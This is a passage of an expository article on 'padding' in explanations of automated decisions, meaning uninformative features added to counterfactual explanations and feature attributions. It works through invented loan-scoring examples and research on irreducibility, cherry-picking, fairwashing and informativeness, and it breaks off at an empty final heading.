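# Padded explanations: adding uninformative content to feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

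## Explanations of automated decisions and what it means to pad one

Banks, employers and universities use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place. An explanation of such a decision describes how the model's inputs led to the result. A separate algorithm usually generates it, and explainable AI is the field that develops these algorithms. Some of the demand for them comes from law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though scholars disagree about what it requires. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to an explanation. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) read it as granting one for certain high-stakes decisions.

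Padding is any element of an explanation that could be removed without losing information. Padding a correct explanation leaves it correct, so a complaint that the provider lied will usually fail, and a critic needs a standard other than truth to judge it by.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model takes in a list of features, which are single inputs such as income or age, and combines them into a score. Here is an invented model, much simpler than anything a bank would use, with income and debt in thousands:

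score = 2 × income − debt + years in current job

She earns 30,000, owes 12,000 and started her job two years ago, so her score is 60 − 12 + 2 = 50. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60, the threshold, so it refuses her the loan. On the application form, she also stated that she has no telephone and answered questions about her housing and her dependants. The model gives all three answers a weight of zero.

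In real credit scoring, the score is often an estimated probability that the borrower will default, and the bank may use it in further calculations before applying a threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender who considers expected profit may accept a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. So explaining the score does not necessarily explain the decision, or vice versa.

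The bank is the provider of the explanation, and the applicant is the recipient. She sees one explanation of one decision and normally can't try other inputs on the model. An auditor, meaning an outside party who checks explanations, might be able to. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) calls for mandatory external audits by auditors with no stake in the outcome.

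### The same refusal, explained in two ways

The bank could write to her: "Had you earned 5,000 more, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, a set of feature changes that would have altered the decision. Such an explanation is called valid if its changes alter the model's decision. This one is valid, since an income of 35,000 gives 70 − 12 + 2 = 60.

Wachter and colleagues did much to popularise counterfactual explanations. Their example is an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time, without anyone having to examine the model's internal workings. They therefore asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, and accepted that there may be several good answers. The refused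 applicant has at least one other, since she would also reach 60 if she paid off 10,000 of her debt.

The other common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to the model's output. The two dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the applicant's output and the model's average output among the features, so that the scores add up exactly to that difference. Each score is the change in output from revealing that feature to the model, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many variations of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with close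 variations counting for more. It then reports a short list of the linear model's weights.

For a linear model like the bank's, SHAP values are easy to calculate by hand. If the features vary independently, a feature's share is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns 38,000, owes 10,000 and has six years in the job, which gives a score of 72.

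| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 38 | 2 | −16 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | 10 | −1 | −2 |

The contributions sum to −22, and 72 − 22 is her score of 50.

The table explains her score of 50, but she wanted to know why the bank said no. It does not give her the figure of 5,000, and she could not work out from the ranking alone that bringing both her debt and her job tenure to the average would raise her score only to 56, which is still too low. Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small constructed model in which one of three features has the largest SHAP value, 10 points out of a total of 22, but can never affect the decision. A feature can therefore be irrelevant because it has no influence on the score, like the telephone in the bank's model, or because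 it changes the score but never the decision, like the feature in their example.

### Padding the two explanations

Now the bank adds something to its letter: "Had you earned 5,000 more and had a telephone, we would have approved the loan."

This is still true, because with both changes she scores 60, the same as with the first alone. Read literally, the bank's sentence means only that the two changes together would have been enough. But the applicant could easily think she needs both, and buy a telephone. The last aim that Wachter and colleagues set out is to help people see what would have to change, and the longer letter does this less well than the shorter one, even though it is accurate.

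Stricter definitions of a counterfactual explanation exclude the longer letter. Fernández-Loría and colleagues require the set of changes to be irreducible, meaning roughly that it no longer reverses the decision if any change is removed. They require this to avoid "superfluous features". An irreducible explanation can still include several features. In a credit refusal that they constructed from real lending data, resetting the loan amount to the average would have reversed the decision, and so would resetting the applicant's income. Another explanation needed two features at once, the upper and lower ends of the applicant's range on FICO, a widely used American credit score. Neither feature is padding, because changing only one of them would not have reversed the decision.

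A padded counterfactual is usually true, but not guaranteed to be. In the bank's model, the telephone has a weight of zero, so adding one to the advice leaves it true. A model with more complicated rules might require a higher income from people with telephones. Earning 5,000 more could then change the decision when earning 5,000 more and getting a telephone would not, and a letter recommending both would be false rather than padded. Greene and colleagues also note that an added feature leaves the new decision unchanged in most cases, but might not with a non-linear model.

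Padding an attribution is even easier. The bank adds three rows to the three already in the table, for telephone, housing and dependants, each with a contribution of zero. The total is still −22. The applicant has twice as many rows to read and learns nothing from the new ones, unless she had wondered whether those features counted. With a real model the list could be far longer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes a rejected applicant who receives the top 100 features by SHAP value when an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan. It also describes an explanation that cites every available feature, although most had no effect on the decision or even on the score. The paper classes the first case as "unnecessary" and the second as "irrelevant". Both contain material the applicant could do without, but the low-ranked features in the first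 case may well have moved the score a little. Whether such entries are padding depends on what the list is supposed to explain.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned early on that users can't reasonably be expected to understand a prediction from the weights if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. For text, LIME therefore limits the number of words in the explanation. But whoever runs the method chooses the limit, and a high limit lets in words that a lower one would exclude.

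### Spam explanations, and padding that nobody intended

The telephone example comes from Greene and colleagues, who gave deliberate padding its name. Their paper proposes an "explanation platform" on which advertisers would bid to place advertisements next to explanations. A job applicant who learns that knowing Python would have won her an interview would also see an advertisement for a Python course. Since advertisers pay more for some topics than for others, a provider who shares in the revenue has a reason to mention the expensive topics even when the explanation doesn't need them. Greene and colleagues define a spam explanation as one that someone has padded with "extra (unnecessary) features" to get a higher price from advertisers. They tested the idea on German credit data, assuming that a few features, including telephone, would attract more expensive advertisements. Adding telephone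 to every explanation that lacked it raised the simulated revenue.

The paper compares the practice to a shop selling customers an extended warranty they are unlikely to need, and remarks that technically nobody could accuse the provider of deception. That seems right about the literal content of the explanation, but rather generous about its effect on someone who acts on it. The platform was a proposal and the spam was simulated, so the paper shows that a motive could exist but does not report any lender who has acted on one.

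A spam explanation is defined by its purpose, which readers cannot see in the text. A letter that mentions a needless telephone reads the same whether someone in the marketing department or the software added that detail. Software can do this unaided. According to Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, many programs that generate counterfactuals use shortcuts instead of searching through all the valid ones, so they can miss a shorter answer. Some methods also don't try to limit the number of features they change. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that without such a limit, ranking features by how often counterfactuals change them cannot separate the features the model uses from those it does not.

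Padding is the broader term. It covers the telephone whether a lender adds it to make money or a careless search leaves it in. Intent matters for blame and perhaps for the remedy, but the applicant is equally ill-informed in both cases.

### Fabrication, cherry-picking and fairwashing

Writers on manipulated explanations discuss several other practices alongside padding, and the borders between them are easy to blur.

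Padding an explanation is different from fabricating one. Goethals and colleagues distinguish a provider who picks a convenient explanation from among the technically correct ones, a provider who goes further and adds superfluous features, and a provider who makes up a false explanation. Martens and colleagues give an example of the last, a credit refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. A small change in wording can turn a padded explanation into a false one. Suppose having a telephone had no effect on a loan decision. "Had you earned 5,000 more and had a telephone, we would have approved the loan" is padded but true, whereas "We refused you because of your income and because you have no telephone" is false. Likewise, a feature attribution that lists the telephone with a contribution of zero is padded, but one that lists it with a contribution of −5 is false.

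Cherry-picking concerns the choice of explanation. Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the one that ranks first under the provider's own criterion. In their example, a lender called Bob says he prefers explanations with few changes. Alice, whom he has turned down, would have got the loan if she had been male. Bob instead tells her that she needed up to 10,000 more income and two more years of work, which is also true but takes more changes. The refused applicant's bank could also cherry-pick without gender being involved. Suppose it has promised to report the smallest sum of money that would have changed the decision, and it also sells debt-consolidation loans. If it tells her to pay off 10,000 of debt and doesn't mention that 5,000 more income would have been enough, it has cherry-picked but not padded, because its explanation contains only one change and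 that change is necessary.

An explanation can be both padded and cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues list five valid counterfactuals for an invented applicant, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One raises her income to €30,000, makes her job permanent and adds five years to her age. Another makes the same changes and also changes her gender to male. Since the first works without the change of gender, that change is padding in the second. A provider who had promised the fewest changes but reported the second would also be cherry-picking, because it ranks last of the five on that criterion. Adding a telephone to an explanation by hand might not count as cherry-picking, because their definition ranks only the explanations that the provider's models and methods produce, and the edited one might not be among them.

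Unlike all of these, fairwashing is an aim. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues coined the word in *Fairwashing* (2019) for promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. To show how easily this could be done, they wrote a program that searches for simple lists of if-then rules that closely imitate an unfair model but treat groups more equally than it does. A company could show an auditor one of these lists as the explanation of its model. Bob's letter to Alice serves the same aim by cherry-picking.

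A lender could also use padding for fairwashing, by hiding gender around the sixtieth line of a list of a hundred features. But fairwashing doesn't require long explanations. The program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote penalises long rule lists during its search, so the misleading explanations it favours are short.

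## What makes an explanation irreducible

The bank's letter about the telephone was true but not irreducible, since it would have been just as good an explanation without the telephone. Researchers have defined irreducibility in several ways, and some explanations are irreducible under one definition but not another.

### From deleted words to changed features

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), developed the condition for programs that sort documents into classes. These programs treat each word or phrase as a feature, so they have too many features to list. Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a set of words such that deleting all of them changes the document's class but deleting only some of them does not. Suppose a filter marks an email as advertising if it contains "discount" or "voucher", and one email contains both. Deleting either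 word alone does not change the class, so the explanation is the pair. Deleting "discount", "voucher" and "Tuesday" also changes the class, but those three words are not an explanation because "Tuesday" is unnecessary.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the definition to automated decisions in general. Deleting a word amounts to setting its feature to zero, which makes little sense for someone's age or income. They instead give each feature a predetermined new value that suits the application, such as the population average. Write x for the applicant, C(x) for the decision about her, and x_S for the applicant after every feature in a set S has taken its new value. Then S is a counterfactual explanation if and only if:

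1. C(x_S) ≠ C(x), and
2. C(x_T) = C(x) for every proper subset T of S, meaning every selection from S that leaves out at least one feature.

They call the first condition "causal", meaning only that these inputs drive the system's decision, not that they cause borrowers to default. This condition amounts to validity, and the second condition is irreducibility.

The telephone letter meets the first condition but fails the second, because the income change alone would also get the applicant the loan. If the bank removes the telephone from the letter, only the income change remains. Its only proper subset is the empty set, which leaves the applicant as she is, and the bank refused her, so the shorter letter is irreducible. By the same reasoning, every valid explanation with a single change is irreducible.

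### Irreducible does not mean shortest

Suppose the bank has fixed three new values for her: an income of 35,000, a debt of 6,000 and six years in the job. In its model (2 × income − debt + years, with a threshold of 60), the possible combinations come out like this:

| Changes made | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | Approved |
| Debt | 56 | Refused |
| Years in job | 54 | Refused |
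| Debt and years | 60 | Approved |
| Income and debt | 66 | Approved |
| Income and years | 64 | Approved |
| All three | 70 | Approved |

Two of these sets are irreducible: income by itself, and debt together with years. The other three approved sets all contain income, which is enough alone. Mathematicians call a working set "minimal" if no proper subset of it works, and "minimum" if no working set has fewer members. Income is both, while debt and years together are only minimal. Every minimum set is also minimal, because removing an unnecessary member would leave a smaller working set.

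A bank that tells her about debt and years has not padded the explanation, since she would need both.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues deliberately do not require the shortest explanation. They imagine a system that warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack. One very short explanation is that the system would not have warned him if he were not male, but this does not help him. A longer explanation listing several changes to his daily habits would be more useful. They therefore let users assign a penalty to changing each feature, so that the search starts with the changes that matter to the reader. An auditor who treated every explanation longer than the shortest as padded would reject explanations like the one about daily habits.

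### Reasons that guarantee a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. A sufficient reason is instead a set of the applicant's own feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Logicians call an irreducible sufficient reason a prime implicant.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call the same thing an "abductive explanation". They compare it with a "contrastive explanation", an irreducible set of features that could change the decision if their values changed and all other features stayed the same. Unlike Fernández-Loría and colleagues, they do not fix the new values in advance. Both definitions cover every combination of values, including impossible ones, so an explanation can satisfy either definition and still contain features that are redundant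 given known constraints between features.

Suppose the bank counts at most ten years in a job and debt cannot fall below zero. The applicant's income of 30,000 and debt of 12,000 then guarantee a refusal, because even ten years in the job would bring her score only to 58. Neither guarantees a refusal alone, because with the same income she would score 70 if she had no debt and ten years in the job, and with the same debt she could get the loan by earning more. So income and debt together form an irreducible sufficient reason. If the bank added that she has no telephone, the reason would still be sufficient but no longer irreducible.

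The contrastive explanations in this case are income alone, since earning 35,000 would be enough, and debt alone, since owing 2,000 would be enough. Time in the job is not one, because even the maximum would take her only to 58.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the two kinds of explanation determine each other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, which means that it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation and would miss one if any feature were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse the decision, so guaranteeing the refusal requires fixing at least one feature in every such set. The applicant has two contrastive explanations, income alone and debt alone, so both features must be fixed.

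The paper's example is a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for anything long, and also for a short item that continues an old thread by an unknown author. Take a short item on a new thread by a known author, which the model predicts the person will read. Changing the length would reverse the prediction, and so would changing the thread and the author together. The prediction therefore has two irreducible sufficient reasons, "short and new thread" and "short and known author". The paper gives the first as the only one, but the second also follows from its theorem, and one can check it directly against the model.

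Real models can have many more irreducible explanations per case. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees on six public datasets and listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for each case. The German credit data averaged about 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations per case, while the Lending dataset averaged about two of each. A rule against reducible explanations would therefore stop padding but could still leave a lender dozens of irreducible ones to choose from.

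Whether an explanation counts as irreducible can depend on whether the new values are fixed or free. Suppose the bank writes, "Had you earned 4,500 more and spent one more year in your job, we would have approved the loan." This is valid, because 69 − 12 + 3 = 60. The raise alone would bring her to 59 and the extra year alone to 51, so both changes are necessary if the values are fixed. If the values are free, the extra year is superfluous, because a slightly larger raise would have been enough.

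A provider who wants to mention a particular feature can exploit this by shrinking the other changes until they fall just short and letting that feature make up the difference. This wouldn't work with the telephone, which has a weight of zero, but it would work with any feature that can raise the score a little. It is debatable whether the extra year in the letter is padding. The applicant can't ignore it and follow only the rest of the advice, and she might prefer a smaller raise and a longer wait. But the letter's irreducibility isn't evidence that the model required her to stay longer in her job.

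### Irreducibility as an axiom

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed axioms, or properties that any explanation method might be expected to have, and worked out which ones can hold together. Their explanations are reasons why a model assigns a class in general, not why it assigns one to a single case. The Irreducibility axiom requires that if any one element is removed from a reason, some possible case has all the remaining elements but belongs to a different class, so those elements alone don't guarantee the class.

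They illustrate their axioms with a college admissions model with four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, has work experience, and has good grades. The model admits everyone who passed the exam, except first-time applicants with neither work experience nor good grades. "Passed the exam and is not a first-time applicant" therefore guarantees admission. "Passed the exam, is not a first-time applicant and has good grades" also guarantees admission, but it violates the axiom because the model admits everyone who meets the first two conditions.

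Good grades do matter to this model, since they decide the outcome for first-time applicants without work experience. The reason that includes the surplus grades therefore satisfies another of the axioms, Relevance, which requires only that each element can make a difference to the class in some case. So checking that a model uses a feature is not enough to show that the feature belongs in a particular explanation.

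The same example shows how easily someone can pad an explanation by accident when they copy it from a model's rules. Amgoud and Ben-Naim write the model as a list of if-then rules, one of which admits applicants who passed the exam, are applying for the first time and have work experience. This is fine as a rule, but as a reason for admission it has one condition too many, because passing the exam and having work experience guarantee admission even for repeat applicants. The paper states that the irreducible reasons for admission correspond to the conditions of its three admitting rules, but two of the three, read literally, fail its own irreducibility axiom.

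#### Checking against a sample

The axiom refers to every possible case, and a real model may have too many to examine. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, studied methods that look only at a sample, such as the training data. Their version of Irreducibility requires that, for each element in an explanation, some case in the sample shows that the other elements alone don't guarantee the class. Their Strong Irreducibility allows that case to come from anywhere in the input space. Despite its name, Strong Irreducibility is easier to satisfy, because the sample is part of the input space and so any explanation that satisfies Irreducibility satisfies it too.

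One of their examples has two yes-or-no features and a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". The sample contains only "no, no", with output 0, and "no, yes", with output 1. Within this sample, the second feature is enough to explain why "no, no" gets a 0, so the first looks superfluous. But the model also outputs 1 for "yes, no", which is missing from the sample, so a true sufficient reason must include both features. An auditor who has only a file of past decisions could make the same mistake and report a necessary feature as padding.

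If "yes, no" is added to the sample, the second feature alone is no longer a valid explanation, and the pair, which was reducible, becomes irreducible. For this reason, the sample-based axiom conflicts with two otherwise attractive properties when every case must get a valid explanation made up of its own feature values: existing explanations are kept when the sample grows, and a larger sample never produces new ones. Irreducibility also conflicts with a requirement to return every valid explanation, because some of them will be padded.

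A more serious conflict is with Coherence, which forbids explanations for two different classes from both fitting the same possible case. Amgoud and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy both Coherence and sample-based Irreducibility if it also gives every case an explanation drawn from its own features. Their example uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals described by 16 features. In this sample, "gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. Both explanations are irreducible, but they violate Coherence because an animal that had feathers and gave milk would fit both.

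One way to restore Coherence is to use only explanations that never conflict with a valid explanation for another class. For the antelope, they found one with 14 of the 16 features, including that it is not venomous and has four legs. Deleting any of the 14 would lose the guarantee against conflicts. They point out that such an explanation may not be very informative. The 14-feature explanation is irreducible if it must keep that guarantee, but heavily padded if it only has to give a reason that holds in the sample. So it is hard to say whether a long explanation is padded without knowing what it is supposed to guarantee.

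#### Counterfactuals without a minimality axiom

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, propose nine axioms for counterfactual explanations, none of which requires irreducibility. The two most relevant here are Weak Validity, which requires the changes to alter the decision, and Novelty, which forbids an explanation from "changing" a feature to the value it already has. They show that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals belong to the family that satisfies both.

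The telephone letter satisfies both, because the changes would have got the applicant the loan and she doesn't have a telephone yet. Amgoud and Cooper's example, a model that suggests where to take a friend, also allows padding. It suggests the beach on any hot day and the cinema on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. One of the counterfactuals they list for the freezing day is a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, although the hot day alone would have been enough to change the suggestion.

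Their framework applies minimality afterwards, to rank the counterfactuals that satisfy the axioms. Some methods keep counterfactuals for which no smaller subset of the changed features would also work, others keep those with the fewest changes, and others keep those closest to the original case by some distance measure. A padded counterfactual is therefore a poor one in this framework, but under the definition of Fernández-Loría and colleagues it is not a counterfactual explanation at all. A bank that had only promised its customers "a counterfactual explanation" could defend the telephone letter by citing the looser definition, so anyone drafting such a requirement would do well to mention irreducibility explicitly.

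### When checking one element at a time is enough

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's axiom involves removing one element at a time, whereas Fernández-Loría and colleagues require every proper subset to fail. An auditor could test for either condition. The single-reversion test undoes each reported change on its own and checks whether the model still gives the new decision. The full-subset test tries every smaller combination of the reported changes. For an explanation with ten changes, the first test takes 10 trials and the second takes 1,022, so it is useful to know when the first is enough.

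Removing one element at a time is always enough to check whether a sufficient reason is irreducible. Adding elements to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, because it can only narrow down the cases to which the reason applies. Suppose a sufficient reason S contains a smaller sufficient reason T. Removing any element of S that is not in T leaves a set that still contains T, so that set is also sufficient. Therefore, if no single element can be removed without losing sufficiency, S contains no smaller sufficient reason.

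Counterfactuals do not generally behave this way, because one change can undo the effect of another. But in a linear model with fixed new values, the single-reversion test is still enough. To prove this, let t be the number of points by which the applicant missed the threshold, and let d_i be the number of points that change i adds to her score. These amounts add up, so a set of changes works exactly when its total is at least t.

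Suppose the reported changes d_i add up to D, with D ≥ t, and that undoing any one of them makes the explanation fail. Then D − d_i < t for every i, so d_i > D − t ≥ 0, and every d_i is positive. Any smaller subset of the changes lacks at least one of them, say change j. Its total is at most D − d_j, since leaving out further positive amounts can only lower it. This is less than t, so no smaller subset works and the explanation is irreducible.

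In the telephone letter, t is 10, the raise adds 10 points and the telephone adds 0. Undoing the telephone change leaves 10 points, which is still enough, so the test shows that the telephone is unnecessary. The proof requires only that the contributions add up, so it also covers logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring that converts such a sum into a probability before comparing it with a threshold.

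Linear models also make it easy to generate irreducible explanations. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) notes that SEDC, Martens and Provost's search program, finds the shortest explanation for any linear model. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how the program multiplies each word's weight by its value in the document and ranks the words by the result. Deleting words from the top of the list until the class changes then gives the shortest explanation, since no other selection of the same size could lower the score by more, and the shortest explanation is always irreducible.

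#### Changes that hide each other

With other models, a padded explanation can pass the single-reversion test. For example, a lender might approve applicants only if they have a bank account (B = 1) and their home address (H) and card address (C) are in the same region. There are two regions, 0 and 1. An applicant has no bank account and both addresses in region 0, so B = H = C = 0. The lender refuses her and explains that she would have got the loan with a bank account and both addresses in region 1.

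| Changes made | B, H, C | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | Refused |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | Approved |
| H | 0, 1, 0 | Refused |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | Refused |
| B and H | 1, 1, 0 | Refused |
| B and C | 1, 0, 1 | Refused |
| H and C | 0, 1, 1 | Refused |
| B, H and C | 1, 1, 1 | Approved |

Undoing any one of the three changes (opening a bank account, moving home and changing the card address) leads to a refusal, so all three appear necessary. But the applicant only needed to open the bank account. If only one of the addresses changes, the two no longer match and the application is refused, so neither address change can be removed on its own. Both can be removed together, so an applicant who followed the explanation would move house unnecessarily.

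If every single reversion fails, a smaller set of changes can still work only when the letter reports at least three changes. Such a set must leave out two or more changes, which would leave none if the letter reported only two. The single-reversion test is therefore conclusive for a letter with two changes, whatever the model.

These sources offer little evidence about how often reducible explanations turn up by accident. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) used SEDC, a program that removes segments of an image until the class changes, to explain how a non-linear model classified 100 pictures of cats. With such a model, SEDC cannot guarantee an irreducible explanation. When the researchers searched the subsets of each explanation, they found that 96 were irreducible and two were not. For the other two, which had 16 and 23 segments, the search ran for more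 than 15 seconds without reaching an answer. The paper concludes that one could leave the check out or make it optional. That may be reasonable for a program that already looks for short explanations, but an auditor can learn very little from this result about a lender with a reason to pad. Fernández-Loría and colleagues include the full check in their search procedure, which goes through every subset of a valid explanation before reporting it.

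### Changes larger than necessary

Irreducibility restricts which features appear in an explanation, but not how much their values change. Suppose the bank had written to the first applicant: "Had you earned 20,000 more, we would have approved the loan." With an income of 50,000, she would have scored 90, far above the threshold of 60. The letter is valid, and it is irreducible because it contains only one change, so it would pass both tests. But an extra 5,000 would have been enough, and she might well give up when she reads the larger figure. This is an example of overshoot, a change to a needed feature that is larger than the decision requires.

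A provider can overshoot without meaning to mislead. If the bank uses the average income of 38,000 as the new value, it overshoots by 3,000 because she needs only 35,000. Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the choice of new values to developers and domain experts, and acknowledge that an average may satisfy a manager but not an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan. For the applicant, they suggest values typical of similar people who got it. That is probably better advice, but it can also overshoot if those people cleared the threshold by a wide margin.

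To rule out overshoot, a definition has to account for the size of the changes. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues let the user rank possible explanations. The user might prefer fewer conditions to more, or a change of one unit to a change of two. An explanation is minimal if it produces the outcome with at least a chosen probability and no higher-ranked explanation does the same. The letter about 20,000 fails this standard if smaller raises rank higher, but passes if the ranking considers only the number of features.

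Wachter and colleagues ask for the smallest change that alters the decision. This also excludes overshoot, provided the program finds the smallest change. If size means the total of all changes, it excludes padding too, since undoing a needless change always makes the total smaller. Which change counts as smallest still depends on how the provider compares a year in a job with a thousand in income.

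## When an added element carries information and when it does not

An irreducible explanation stops working if any part is removed. But the recipient may already know one of its parts or be unable to use it, and she may need a part that can be removed from a reducible explanation. Other tests of whether a part is informative depend on which cases can actually occur, what the recipient learns about the model, and what she is trying to decide.

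### Features that imply one another

Suppose a clinic's model gives priority to patients whose records contain both "female" and "pregnant". If the records could hold any combination of values, including a pregnant man, only the two entries together would guarantee priority, so "female and pregnant" would be an irreducible sufficient reason. But if the clinic records only women as pregnant, "pregnant" guarantees priority by itself and "female" is redundant.

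Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring impossible cases lets in another kind of idle reason. In a banking version of one of their examples, a model checks only for an overdraft and approves everyone who has none. Nobody can have an overdraft without a bank account. For an applicant with neither, an auditor who ignores impossible cases would therefore count "no bank account" as an irreducible sufficient reason for approval, even though the model never checks for an account.

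To remove such reasons, Cooper and Amgoud compare each reason's coverage, the set of possible cases that fit it. They discard a sufficient reason if another sufficient reason for the same decision covers all the same cases and more. Under this rule, they discard "no bank account" because "no overdraft" covers everyone without an account, and also people who have an account but aren't overdrawn. In their own example, a model outputs yes for anyone who is female or pregnant, so a pregnant woman has two irreducible reasons, "female" and "pregnant". They discard "pregnant" because "female" also covers women who aren't pregnant.

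Comparing coverage doesn't remove "female" from the clinic's reason, because "pregnant" and "female and pregnant" cover exactly the same patients. Cooper and Amgoud therefore add a minimality condition. Of the reasons left after the comparison, they discard any that contains a smaller one, which leaves "pregnant".

A decision can have many idle reasons. In another of their examples, the model has eleven yes-or-no features but uses only the eleventh, which is "yes" exactly when at least five of the other ten are. Someone with "yes" for everything has 252 irreducible reasons that each cite five features the model ignores, and one that cites the feature it uses. Only that one remains after the reasons are compared by coverage. A provider who ignored coverage could choose among the other 252 to mention whichever features it liked, and the reason it gave would still be true and irreducible.

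Cooper and Amgoud find that constraints make explanations much harder to compute. The auditor also has to know the constraints, and the recipient may not know them. Suppose a bank offers student accounts only to people under 25. The bank can infer "under 25" from "student account", but an applicant who doesn't know the rule learns something from seeing both.

### What the recipient can rule out about the model

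*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines information by which models a recipient can rule out. The recipient begins with a class F of models she considers possible. Once she knows her own result, she keeps only the models in F that would have given it, a set called F_predict. The explanation narrows this set to F_explain, the models for which the same explanation would also have been correct.

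An explanation is "non-trivial" if it rules out at least one model. To be "informative", it must also restrict what the model could do in other cases. Draw n cases at random and consider every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative for that n if there is a positive probability that F_explain can no longer produce one of those combinations. In symbols, with S for the sample and | S for a model's outputs on it:

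Pr( F_explain | S ⊊ F_predict | S ) > 0

Whether an added element carries information depends on what the applicant already knows about the model. A gradient, for example, lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes from her current value. If she knows that the model is linear, her score and the gradient together determine the whole model. But if the model might also have wiggles too small to matter to the score, the gradient at her position could come entirely from a wiggle. It is then compatible with any outputs that the model could have given to any finite sample of other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear models but completely uninformative for linear models with wiggles.

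They prove similar results for three other kinds of explanation:

- SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about single features, and its depth is the largest number of questions it can ask about one case. The SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed and still give any outputs to a random sample. If she knows that the depth is at most K, the tree has at most 2^K different outputs, and the SHAP values do narrow the possibilities.
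- An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 32,000 and debt above 10,000", together with the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision. If the share is below 100%, a deep tree could put the exceptions anywhere, so the anchor is uninformative. If it is exactly 100%, she knows the decision for a whole region of cases.
- A counterfactual is "weak" if it is merely valid, and "strong" if it is also the closest case with a different decision. Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions, because they reveal the decision at a single point. Strong ones are informative, because she also learns that every closer case would get the same decision as hers.

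A counterfactual can tell a loan applicant little even without padding. "Had you earned 5,000 more, we would have approved the loan" is as short as a counterfactual can be, but if the model could be arbitrarily complicated, she can't even conclude that 6,000 more would have worked. A guarantee that the letter is irreducible wouldn't help much, at least if the new values are fixed, since she would learn the decision for only a few more exact combinations of values. The letter would be informative if it guaranteed that no smaller change of any kind would have worked, but Günther and colleagues point out that the usual shortcut searches can't guarantee this.

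Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap. Their remedy is to tell recipients how simple the model is, for example by stating the maximum depth of a tree.

Suppose the refused applicant knows that the bank's score never falls when someone earns more, owes less, stays longer in a job or gets a telephone. She can conclude from the short letter that the bank would lend to anyone who earns at least 35,000, owes at most 12,000 and has at least two years in the job, with or without a telephone. She can conclude this only about people with a telephone from the letter that adds one. In this case the padding makes the letter less informative, and the two tests give the same result.

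A row in a feature attribution can be informative even if removing it leaves the total unchanged. Suppose a loan applicant knows that the bank's model is linear, and a row gives the telephone a contribution of zero. The row is informative in the sense that it lets her rule out every model that gives telephones any weight. If the bank had promised to list every feature with a non-zero contribution, she would learn just as much from the row's absence.

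The definition is strict because it counts even contrived models as possible, even though an applicant who assumes that banks use fairly smooth models will usually be right. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful rules of thumb, for instance in debugging. For high-stakes uses, they treat informativeness as necessary but far from sufficient. Their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, so it is better at showing how little a recipient can safely infer than at showing which elements are padding.

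### What the recipient is trying to decide

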